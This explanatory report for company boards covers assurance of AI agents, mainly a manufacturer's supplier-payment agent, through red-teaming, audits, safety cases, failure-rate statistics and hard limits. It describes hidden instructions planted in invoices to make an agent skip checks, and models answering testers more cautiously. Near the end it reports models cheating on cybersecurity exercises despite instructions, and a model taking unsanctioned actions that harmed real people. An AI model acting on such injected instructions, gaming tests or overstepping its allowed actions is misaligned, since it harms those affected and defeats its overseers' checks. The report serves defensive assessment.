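In a **red-team exercise**, testers deliberately try to make a system fail. They could send the manufacturer's agent forged invoices, or email accounts payable from a fake address asking to change a supplier's bank details. Good testers also combine weaknesses that might look minor if reported separately. They might persuade a rushed clerk to approve a fake supplier, then hide an instruction in its first invoice that makes the agent skip the match with a purchase order.

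When testers attack a system and fail, they show only that they couldn't find a way in with the time and access they had, so weaknesses may remain. The board should therefore ask who the testers were, how long they worked and what they didn't try.

Models may also behave differently during a test. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko describes an experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The differences were small on average, but the models answered people from AI companies more cautiously. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. The manufacturer's test invoices should therefore look like real ones and arrive the usual way.

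**Internal audit** can examine the model, the systems and the company's decisions together. Its main weakness here is that few internal auditors know how to attack a language model. Gomez and colleagues compare three ways to staff it. Employees know the company and can safely see sensitive data, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm can start quickly and has done many audits, but knows the company less well. They favour the third option, which is to keep an internal head of audit who brings in specialists.

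That would suit the manufacturer. Its own auditors could compare bank records with deliveries, and a specialist firm could spend two weeks attacking the agent. The arrangement can also change as the company learns. The British bank Monzo outsourced its internal audit in 2018, later shared the work with an outside firm, and by 2024 did most of it in-house.

High-risk areas normally get an audit once a year. If the vendor replaced the model between audits, the manufacturer could order a rapid review, which takes six to eight weeks and gives only limited assurance. It could also have a program compare every payment with the supplier list each night, though someone would have to check that program too.

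Schuett cites several studies in which internal audit helped companies prevent and detect fraud. Brundage and colleagues don't consider internal audit independent enough to convince outsiders on its own. This lack of independence matters much less when a manufacturer's own directors want to know what is going wrong than when the manufacturer wants to persuade an insurer.

**Incident and near-miss records** show what happens under real conditions. In aviation, near misses are often early warnings of accidents. If an AI agent split an invoice to avoid needing a signature, the board would learn more from a record of it than from a month of correct payments.

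The records contain only what somebody noticed and was willing to report. The agent handles about 24,000 invoices a year, so a year with no recorded near misses probably means that staff aren't recording them. Brundage and colleagues point out that reporting works only if employees are protected from retaliation. The manufacturer should also ask the vendor about failures at other customers, although the vendor has an obvious reason to say little.

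### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers write them for aircraft, nuclear plants and other systems whose failure could kill people. The manufacturer's board accepted at most a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of losing more than $10 million. A safety case for the fraud part of that limit could start from the claim that a fraud through the payment agent will not cost more than $10 million, which four further claims support.

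1. The bank refuses to pay out more than $2 million a day. The evidence is the bank's written confirmation and a test payment that it rejected.
2. The agent has no other way to move money. The evidence is a list of all its logins and permissions, which the security chief has checked.
3. Someone outside accounts payable compares the bank statement with delivery records every working day. The evidence is a log of the checks, and the results when auditors plant a false payment.
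4. That person can stop payments immediately. The evidence is a timed test.

The longest normal gap between checks is a holiday weekend. If a fraud began on Friday and the checker found it on Tuesday morning, the company would have lost four days of payments, or $8 million. A loss above $10 million would take six days, so the checker would have to miss the fraud at least twice in a row. The directors can now ask how often the checker could miss a fraud that many times.

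The argument covers only the stated claim, so it doesn't deal with an agent that overpays every genuine supplier by one percent, leaks bank details or halts the factory. It could also omit a possibility nobody considered, such as a fraudster who forges the delivery records as well. Whoever writes a safety case usually wants the project to go ahead, so someone else should try to find flaws in the argument before the board relies on it.

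### Four levels of assurance for developers

None of this gives the manufacturer much information about the company that built the model. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues, a group of more than 40 researchers, proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of such companies. Higher levels require more access and leave auditors less to take on trust.

| Level | Access | What the auditors still can't rule out | When feasible | Rough cost |
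|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months; queries to several versions of a model, some with safeguards off; a few internal documents and interviews | False statements by the company | Now | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some of the model's internal workings, samples of logs, full safety cases, interviews across the company | Deliberate deception, or problems outside the samples | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
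| AAL-3, high | Several years; all models, records and relevant staff | Very sophisticated deception | Perhaps early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, tamper-evident records, surprise inspections, tests of the chips | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of | Perhaps late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

AAL-1 matched best practice at the time. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for all developers of frontier models, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, and their target dates for reaching both depend on large investments starting soon. AAL-4 would be strict enough to verify a treaty between rival countries. It would need, for example, a reliable way to show that a company hadn't secretly trained another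 model.

An audit's assurance level describes how confident the auditors are in their findings, not how safe the company is. An AAL-3 audit could leave little doubt that a developer was careless.

The higher levels cover the whole company because an accurate finding about one model can be misleading. A developer's public chatbot might have excellent safeguards while its own engineers use a more capable version with few safeguards. Someone could also steal a model and run it without any.

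Some members of the group work for organisations that would gain from more auditing, including AIUC, the testing company UL Solutions and two nonprofits that evaluate models. This is a reason to be somewhat cautious about their recommendations, but less so about their admission that the top two levels don't yet work.

The proposal doesn't cover companies that only use AI, but Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a company can be fully credible only if someone has also audited the model it relies on. By that standard, the manufacturer can get good assurance about its payment cap but not yet about its agent as a whole.

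### When a finding should expire

Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to list the conditions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. The conditions would include the model version, the safeguard settings and how customers access the model. This matters even if the model stays the same, because a new tool or a looser filter can make it more dangerous.

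For the manufacturer, a finding that the agent resists forged invoices could expire when any of these happens:

- The vendor changes the model or its instructions.
- Someone lowers the confidence threshold.
- The agent gains access to another system.
- Six months pass.

The last condition is necessary because attackers change too. Gomez and colleagues note that in August 2025 Anthropic described cyberattacks in which people still closely directed its model. By November it had disclosed a campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the work. A test from that summer could have been out of date by winter, even if the company had changed nothing.

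There is no agreed definition of how much a product must change before an earlier finding is no longer valid. If every small update counted, a vendor that updated its product weekly would never have a valid finding. The manufacturer could rerun a short set of automatic tests after each update and save the full exercise for a new model, but only if the vendor announces its updates.

### Audits of developers since the proposal

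METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has produced much of the published work. Brundage and colleagues count its 2025 review of an Anthropic report among the first AAL-1 audits. Anthropic argued in the report that the risk of sabotage by certain Claude models was very low. METR read the unredacted drafts and asked for more evidence, and both the report and the review went through several revisions.

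Reviews can reach unwelcome conclusions. In March 2026, METR (2026) found the evidence in a later Anthropic sabotage report generally clear. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of AI that automates AI research and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR thought the sample and the questions were too weak to show much about the overall risk. In an updated version of its review, METR added that the argument relied substantially on evidence Anthropic hadn't published.

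METR has also begun to compare companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, assessed the risk that AI agents inside those companies would operate outside their developers' control.

In October Anthropic began to give a METR team deeper access, similar to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The first result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but to avoid helping other developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained unsure how to read it.

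*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the agreements OpenAI signed with four outside assessors on November 16. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, is sending six people for four months to test whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks they are getting less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive promised in September.

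The latest projects last longer and have more access than AAL-1 calls for. But each addresses only a few questions, and AAL-2 would also require a broader look at the company's practices. None is likely to show the manufacturer whether its agent would pay a forged invoice.

More audits should follow, because Illinois now requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year (Transparency Coalition, *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*). The White House Accord also requires six developers to hire outside auditors by December 31. These developers have set a January date for board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

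### Who pays the auditor and who may publish

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, who may then hesitate to criticise a client they want to keep. Brundage and colleagues consider it essential that the fee doesn't depend on the result, but not sufficient, because the auditor may still hope for more work. In financial auditing, a common warning sign is a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. AI auditors may find it hard to stay below that, since so few companies build frontier models. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay the auditor.

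Auditors can lose their independence without being paid. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, partly because METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges adds that METR is too small for the task and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, told Krywko that seating auditors among a developer's employees was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

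Keeping auditors at a distance would cause other problems. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. He also worries about auditors making friends at the company. Limiting auditors' terms and changing the team every year or two would probably help, though few people are qualified to do the work.

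The right to publish matters as much as the fee. Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, as Mowshowitz quotes it, OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. But Apollo can't publish what employees told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. A director reading such a report should look for these refusals first.

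Auditors also need oversight. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises this issue about the White House Accord, though Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms. Brundage and colleagues propose a body like the one that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the Enron scandal. California has taken a first step with a law that sets up a register of AI auditors and bars anyone else from conducting AI audits. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

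### What a small customer can get from a developer

The manufacturer pays its software vendor $240,000 a year, less than the cheapest audit that Brundage and colleagues describe would cost. It also has no contract with the model's developer, which would have no reason to admit the manufacturer's auditors.

The manufacturer can still read whatever the developer publishes. A developer that has paid for one audit can share a summary with all its customers at almost no extra cost, so a small customer can reasonably ask for it. The summary should include the assurance level, the conditions for expiry and a description of what the developer redacted. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report only to the developer's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators.

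The manufacturer would do better to ask the vendor. Before signing a contract, it can request advance notice of model changes, copies of the agent's logs and permission to attack a test version. It will have less influence once its payments depend on the product. It could also join other customers in paying for one audit of the vendor, as European banks and insurers already do with large cloud providers.

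If the vendor refuses all of this, the manufacturer can compensate by giving the agent less power. It could lower the daily cap from $2 million to $1.5 million, which would still cover an average working day's payments of about $1.4 million. Staff could approve larger payments on busy days.

### A request list for the payment agent

The audit committee could send the CFO this list, with a date for each answer.

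| Request | Who provides it | Obtainable today? |
|---|---|---|
| Written confirmation of the payment cap and supplier list, and a test of both | Bank | Yes |
| A list of everything the agent can access | Security chief | Yes |
| A record of incidents and near misses | Accounts payable | Yes, if staff report them |
| A safety case for the $10 million limit, with an independent review | Risk manager and internal audit | Yes |
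| Red-team results for the agent as the company uses it | Outside testers | Yes, with the vendor's permission |
| The exact model version, and notice before it changes | Vendor | Often, if the contract requires it |
| A SOC 2 Type 2 report that covers processing integrity | Vendor | Partly: many reports omit processing integrity |
| An ISO/IEC 42001 or AIUC-1 certificate and its scope | Vendor | From some vendors |
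| Details of failures at other customers | Vendor | Rarely |
| The model's system card | Developer | Yes, for most leading models |
| A summary of an outside audit of the developer | Developer | From a few developers, on some subjects |
| The full audit report, without redactions | Developer | No |
| An AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit of the developer | Developer | No: not yet feasible |
| A guarantee that the model will never obey a hidden instruction | Nobody | No |

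The first four cost little and don't depend on the vendor, so the committee could reasonably expect them within a month. It should get them before the agent's next increase in spending or access.

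## What test results can show about rare failures

If an AI agent never fails in testing, a board can use the number of trials to work out how often the agent might still fail. The answer is usually reassuring about everyday errors but much less so about failures that happen once in a million actions, which may be the ones that threaten a company's survival.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails at random in a fraction *p* of its trials. It gets through one trial without failing with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* independent trials with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean result, statisticians usually look for the rate at which such a result would have only a 5% chance:

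(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the rule of three: after *n* independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates an upper bound on the rate of harmful answers for public sets of test prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, the bound is 0.57%, or one in 174. With 2,100 prompts, it is 0.14%, or one in 701.

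The true rate may be far below the bound. An agent that passes 2,100 trials may never fail, or it may fail once in 1,000 actions, and the test can't show which. If the testers see one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*.

A short test is often enough for common failures. The manufacturer whose AI agent pays its suppliers wants its staff to catch at least 95% of forged invoices. If the staff catch all of the first 59 that auditors plant, the company has good evidence that they meet the target. If they miss one, the auditors need to plant 93 in total, and the staff need to catch the other 92.

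### How often a flawed system passes

False certification means approving a system on the strength of a clean result when its true failure rate is too high. The chance of this is (1 − *p*)^*n*, the same expression as before. Kaur gives these figures:

| True failure rate | Chance that 520 trials are clean | Chance that 2,100 trials are clean | Trials needed to keep false certification below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
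| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Almost zero | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 299,572 |

A test with 520 trials will almost certainly expose an agent that fails once in 100 actions, but an agent that fails once in 1,000 will pass more often than not. Each time the failure rate falls by a factor of ten, testers need ten times as many trials to have the same chance of seeing a failure.

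Kaur examined eight public test sets and found that seven were large enough for the 1-in-100 standard, but none were large enough for the 1-in-1,000 standard. In nine documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful answers and trials. A director who reads that testers "observed no failures" should ask how many trials they ran.

### Where longer tests stop helping

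Directors can also judge a clean result by how much it should change their estimate of the failure rate. Suppose they think an agent's failure rate is equally likely to be one in 100 actions or one in 200. After 520 clean trials, they should consider the lower rate about 14 times as likely as the higher one. If the two candidate rates were one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the same result would make the lower rate only 1.3 times as likely. The result would barely change their estimate if the rates were one in 10,000 and one in 20,000.

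Testers need about 1.4/*p* trials for a clean result to make the lower of two such rates twice as likely as the higher rate, *p*. Kaur assumes that no one can feasibly run more than 100,000 independent trials, which puts the boundary at a failure rate of about 1.4 in 100,000, or one in 72,000. For rarer failures, no feasible benchmark gives even this modest amount of evidence. Kaur argues that people should then look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

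The limit of 100,000 trials is an assumption, and a company with cheap automatic tests could run more. With a million trials, the boundary would fall to one in 720,000. But the trials would have to differ in ways that matter, and a person or a program would have to judge every result. If the judge missed half the failures, the upper bound on the true rate would roughly double.

Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with making weapons, lies below the boundary, because nobody has good measurements of how often models give such help. Kaur also disagrees with critics who consider safety benchmarks nearly worthless, because benchmarks work well above the boundary. An agent that failed once in 100 actions would average about five failures in 520 trials, so seeing only one would be evidence that the true rate was lower.

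### Why a sharper test beats a longer one

Testers learn more from a trial that a flawed system will probably fail and a sound system will probably pass. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a team of experts attacks a system and adapts each attempt to what it has learned. The team breaks 90% of flawed systems and 10% of sound ones. Sound systems therefore resist nine times as often as flawed ones, so if the team fails to break a system, the odds that it is sound become nine times as high. Directors who had given the system a 50% chance of being sound should now raise that to 90%. A test would need about 4,400 fixed prompts to provide as much evidence about a failure rate of one in 1,000.

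A different team might break 90% of flawed systems and 85% of sound ones. Its record against flawed systems would look just as impressive, but five failed attacks by this team would provide less evidence than one by the other team. If a firm advertises how often it breaks into AI systems, a customer therefore needs to know the separate rates for flawed and sound systems.

Kaur counts a whole attack campaign as one trial, however many prompts the experts send, because each prompt depends on the earlier ones. To repeat the trial, the company needs to run a new campaign from the beginning, for example with different people.

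The testers also have to show that they can find the flaw when it exists. The manufacturer could give its outside testers a copy of the payment agent with invoice matching switched off. If they can't make even that copy pay a forged invoice, their failure to make the real agent pay one is only weak evidence that it is safe.

Some hard limits are easy to test for the same reason. If the bank had forgotten to set up the manufacturer's daily cap, a test payment of $2.1 million would almost certainly go through, so one rejected payment is strong evidence that the cap works, at least on that day and through that channel. No single forged invoice could be such strong evidence about the model.

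### An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day

Suppose a retailer's agent takes 10,000 consequential actions a day, such as issuing refunds and changing orders, or 3.65 million a year. If the agent has passed 2,100 trials without a failure, that result is compatible with about 5,200 failures a year, or 14 a day.

Whether 5,200 failures would matter depends on how much harm each one does. If the agent refunds $40 too much each time, the retailer loses about $208,000 a year, a small loss for a large company. But if a single failure could expose every customer's card details, the test is nowhere near good enough.

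The retailer would need about three million trials without a failure to support a claim that the agent's failure rate is below one in a million. Even then, the agent could fail three or four times a year.

The retailer could treat real use as the test, though it would be exposed to the failure throughout. At 10,000 actions a day, the agent would take 300 days to reach three million, and somebody would have to check every action and find no failures. But Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major new models appear about every 110 days. If the vendor replaced the model that often, the agent would complete only 1.1 million actions on each version, which could support a failure rate of about 2.7 in a million at best.

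The manufacturer is in a better position on small losses. Its agent handles about 24,000 invoices a year, so 2,100 clean test invoices are compatible with about 34 wrong payments a year. At the average of $15,000 each, these would cost about $510,000, within the $1 million a year that the board accepts for ordinary errors.

The manufacturer's board accepts at most a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of losing more than $10 million. By the rule of three, experience alone could show that the risk is within this limit only after 3,000 years without such a loss. The manufacturer therefore has to rely on the payment cap and the daily check of its bank statement, which limit the loss however often the model fails.

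### What the arithmetic assumes

The rule of three applies only if the trials are independent, the tests resemble real use, and the system stays the same. Companies will often break all three conditions.

People who write test prompts tend to produce many variations on a few ideas. If an agent handles one variation correctly, it will probably handle the others too, so testing the others adds little evidence. Statisticians make a rough correction by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average number of trials in a group and *ρ* measures how closely results within a group agree. With groups of 25 and a *ρ* of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. A test with 2,100 prompts provides only about as much evidence as 620 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.14% to about 0.5%.

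Measured accuracy also depends on the mix of cases in the test. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) describes an image recognition system that correctly identifies 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its accuracy will be 94% in a test with 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% in a test with 100 cats and 900 dogs. Both results are correct for their tests, but if the customer has about four cats for every three dogs, the accuracy in use will be 90.7%.

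The manufacturer's test would have the same problem as one with too many cats if it consisted mostly of tidy printed invoices from familiar suppliers. If forgeries usually arrive as blurred scans, the agent could make no mistakes on the test, and the result would still put no useful upper limit on how many forgeries it will pay.

Kaur found that prompts in two public test sets resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real user queries. But those queries came from ordinary use, so the test sets may still closely match real attacks. A model may also behave differently in tests than in use.

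After a small update, a company can reasonably give earlier test results some weight. But it can't simply add last year's two million trials without a failure to this year's one million and report three million.

### Why two controls may be little better than one

When a company doubts one control, it often adds another. Suppose a fraud detector misses 1% of bad payments, and a clerk who reviews the payments afterwards also misses 1%. If their misses are independent, one bad payment in 10,000 gets past both (1% × 1%). If the clerk misses exactly the same payments as the detector, the review catches nothing extra, and one in 100 still gets through.

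The chance that both miss a bad payment is the chance that the detector misses it, multiplied by the chance that the clerk misses a payment *that the detector has missed*. The clerk's average record doesn't give the second figure, because the forgeries that fool the detector are likely to be the well-made ones, which are also the hardest for the clerk to catch.

Even a partial overlap between the two controls' misses removes most of the benefit of using both. If half of each control's misses are forgeries too good for either to detect, and the other half are random slips, together they would miss about one in 200 bad payments, about 50 times as many as if their misses were independent.

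| How the misses overlap | Bad payments that pass both controls | Number per year, out of 3,650 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 10,000 | Fewer than 1 |
| Half of the misses shared | About 1 in 200 | About 18 |
| All shared | 1 in 100 | About 37 |

A company can overestimate the protection from such controls if it tests each one separately. If the detector caught all of about 300 planted bad payments, that would support a miss rate of at most 1%, and the same result for the clerk would support the same rate. Multiplying the two rates to get a combined rate of one in 10,000 assumes that the misses are independent, which the separate tests don't measure. To support that figure directly, the auditors would have to plant about 30,000 bad payments and find that none got past both controls.

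A cheaper check is to give the clerk forgeries that the detector has missed. If the clerk is given 29 and catches them all, the clerk probably misses no more than 10% of these forgeries, and the two controls together probably miss no more than about one in 1,000 of all forgeries.

The company can also choose controls that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. A second AI model reading the same invoice might accept the same false statement as the first, but the bank's list of approved accounts doesn't depend on the invoice.

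### What Waymo's record shows about injuries and deaths

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has one of the longest public records of any AI system. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, adjusting for where its cars drive most.

The cars had about 180 crashes that injured anyone, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,020 that human drivers would have had. They had about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the 58 that human drivers would have had. Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

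Waymo published these figures itself, but it also released the underlying data, and outside research is consistent with them. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by IIHS, an American road safety organisation funded by car insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. IIHS found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. In Austin, where Waymo had driven much less, its crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate, probably because the sample was small.

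The researchers had to decide which crashes to count, because driverless car companies must report many scrapes that human drivers never mention to the police. The institute judged that only 22% of 736 crashes by several companies' automated cars were serious enough that a human driver would have reported them. A company that replaces clerks with an AI agent has the same problem, because the software may log every small error, while the clerks corrected theirs without recording them.

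Waymo's record shows much less about deaths. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, gives the American rate as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse than human drivers. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, it would need about 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the fleet was no worse on injuries.

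Waymo's cars have driven just under 275 million miles in total and have been involved in at least one fatal crash. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo car, was thrown in front of another vehicle and died. The Waymo car doesn't appear to have caused the crash, which was the only fatal one the article mentions among 78 serious crashes over seven months.

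At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. A fleet just as dangerous would have one death or none about 20% of the time by chance. The comparison is rough because the national rate covers all kinds of roads and vehicles, but it shows that a low count proves little. Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and doesn't report them separately.

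According to a RAND estimate cited in *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a fleet would have to drive about five billion miles to show that it causes 20% fewer deaths than human drivers. The paper criticises such estimates for using a statistical approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. A larger improvement would take fewer miles to demonstrate, so Waymo may not need to drive nearly that far.

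The steep fall in serious injuries is still a good reason to expect fewer deaths. Waymo's software removes the risks of drunk driving and speeding. In the company's simulations of real fatal crashes in one Arizona city, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash. These arguments depend on driverless cars killing people in much the same ways as human drivers do. A new kind of failure, rare but usually fatal, might not show up in the injury figures before it killed someone.

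Two incidents suggest how rare failures could arise. In October 2025 a Waymo car that was not approved for freeways drove onto one by mistake and stopped in a lane. An SUV that steered around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, so its hundreds of millions of miles provide little evidence about how its cars behave on freeways. In April 2026 a Chinese operator's robotaxis stopped across the city of Wuhan, apparently all at once, and several crashes seem to have followed. Adding up miles as though each car were a separate trial does not account for the risk of a fault that affects the whole fleet.

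Waymo's crash record also combines many versions of its software, because smaller groups would contain too few crashes to compare. Before releasing a new version, Waymo uses simulations, other tests and a safety case to decide whether it is safe enough. It later uses the crash record to check that decision. Most companies that use AI agents will have much shorter records than Waymo's, so they have even more reason to assess safety before deployment and use the record as a later check.

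### Fixing the acceptable failure rate in advance

If a test can only show that failures are rarer than some figure, somebody has to decide which figure is low enough. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose making that decision a formal step. They note that neither the EU's AI Act nor the main American framework for AI risk states an acceptable failure rate.

Their procedure has two stages. An authority first publishes the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions in which the system must meet it. Testers then sample the system's behaviour within that range and calculate an upper bound on its failure rate. The system passes only if the bound is no higher than the published rate. If the developer materially changes the system, or the customer uses it in new conditions, the testers repeat the second stage.

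Levy and Perl take their model from aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. Engineers can establish this without a billion hours of flight because they can read the rules that aircraft software follows and trace them back to requirements. They can't do this with a neural network.

Levy and Perl therefore use statistics in place of inspection. Their method makes small random changes to an input, such as adding glare to a photograph of a pedestrian, and records the confidence score the network gives its highest-scoring wrong answer. It then fits a bell curve to those scores to estimate how often the network would choose a wrong answer. On networks small enough for an exact calculation, the estimates were within 1% of the true figure.

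That is impressive for ordinary error rates, but an error of even 0.01% would be 100,000 times as large as a one-in-a-billion risk. The method gives a formal guarantee only if the scores follow a bell curve, and they often didn't when the researchers added typing errors to text for language models. It also doesn't cover deliberate attacks, such as forged invoices.

Levy and Perl use the aviation figure in their example of an automatic braking system, and suggest calculating the sample size with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula. For a margin of error of one in a billion at 99% confidence, the formula requires about two quintillion samples. Their example is hypothetical, and they acknowledge that the method still needs to be tested on a real system.

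Separating the two stages is useful even with simpler tests. Engineers can estimate how often an agent fails and what it would cost to make it fail less. These estimates can't tell them how much harm is acceptable, because that depends on what the agent is worth to the company, what else the money could buy and who would be hurt. Levy and Perl compare the choice to setting a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will tolerate in return for faster travel.

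Kaur shows how such a judgment affects the size of the test. Suppose the directors consider approving an unsafe system 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and initially think the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A test without a failure should then persuade them to approve the system only if it makes the system 100 times as likely to be safe as unsafe. If "unsafe" means one failure in 100 actions and "safe" means half that rate, this takes 915 trials without a failure. If "unsafe" means one in 10,000, it takes about 92,000. An engineer can do the calculation, but the figure of 100 has to come from people entitled to weigh one error against the other.

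A company's directors should decide what failure rate is acceptable when the company would bear the losses, but a regulator has a better claim to decide when the harm would fall on people outside it. Whoever decides should set the rate before seeing any test results. The team that built an agent usually wants to release it, and if the team can choose the standard afterwards, it will be tempted to choose one that the agent has already met.

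The retailer's board could start with the annual loss it is willing to accept. If that is $1 million and a failure costs up to $50,000, the board can tolerate 20 failures a year in 3.65 million actions. To support that rate, the testers would need about 550,000 trials without a failure. If they can run only 100,000, the agent might fail about 110 times a year, at a cost of up to $5.5 million. Rather than accept that loss or wait for a longer test, the board could require a hard limit of $9,000 on each action, which would keep losses from even 110 failures within $1 million.

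## Where executives expect more than technical controls can guarantee

Training, instructions and monitoring make an AI agent less likely to fail, but they can't rule out a loss the company couldn't survive, and boards get into trouble when they assume otherwise. A hard limit, which the company enforces outside the model, caps how much a failure can cost.

### What a payment cap guarantees

Suppose the manufacturer whose AI agent pays its suppliers gives a second agent the job of buying spare parts. This agent pays from a separate bank account, and the bank refuses to pay out more than $100,000 a day from it. An employee compares the bank statement with delivery records and finds any bad payment within two days. The most the company can lose through payments is

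2 days × $100,000 a day = $200,000.

The bound is the same whether the failure comes from a misread invoice, a forged one or a faulty update, so the company doesn't need to know why the agent might fail. But the bound depends on the bank enforcing the cap. If the company only wrote "never pay more than $100,000 a day" into the agent's instructions, it would be relying on the model to limit its own mistakes. A cap in the payment software is better than an instruction, provided the agent can't change the software's settings.

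The two days are less certain than the $100,000 because they depend on a person making the check. If that employee takes two weeks' holiday and nobody fills in, the loss could reach $1 million. The company can prevent this by keeping only $200,000 in the account and having someone read the statement before each top-up. If nobody is there to read it, the account runs out of money and the loss stops at $200,000.

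Losses that don't pass through the account each need a limit of their own.

| Loss | Why the payment cap doesn't help | A hard limit that would |
|---|---|---|
| The agent leaks suppliers' data | Sending data costs nothing | The agent's login can open only the records of spare-parts suppliers |
| The agent deletes records | No money leaves the account | The login can read records but not delete them, and can't reach the backups |
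| The agent promises to buy more than the company needs | The bill arrives later, and another account may pay it | The purchasing system sends no order above $5,000 without a manager's signature |

Hard limits also take work and make an agent less useful. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the company's programming agent, describes isolating the agent's tools as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. So companies are tempted to rely on softer controls. Five expectations about those controls come up often.

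### "The model will follow its instructions"

Developers train models to follow instructions, and a company adds its own, such as "pay only approved suppliers". The training and instructions make the model more likely to comply, but they don't guarantee that any particular payment will go to an approved supplier.

Clear instructions can make AI models much less likely to cheat. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 leading models 23 cybersecurity exercises and counted how often they cheated. Under the strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some exercises by cheating under those instructions, and four models cheated more often when told not to.

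An incident in July is more troubling. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access and without the usual safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

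Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the worst of these runs in a simulation. The model attacked just as often when they added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the target was a real person uninvolved in the exercise. Yet when they asked it directly, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

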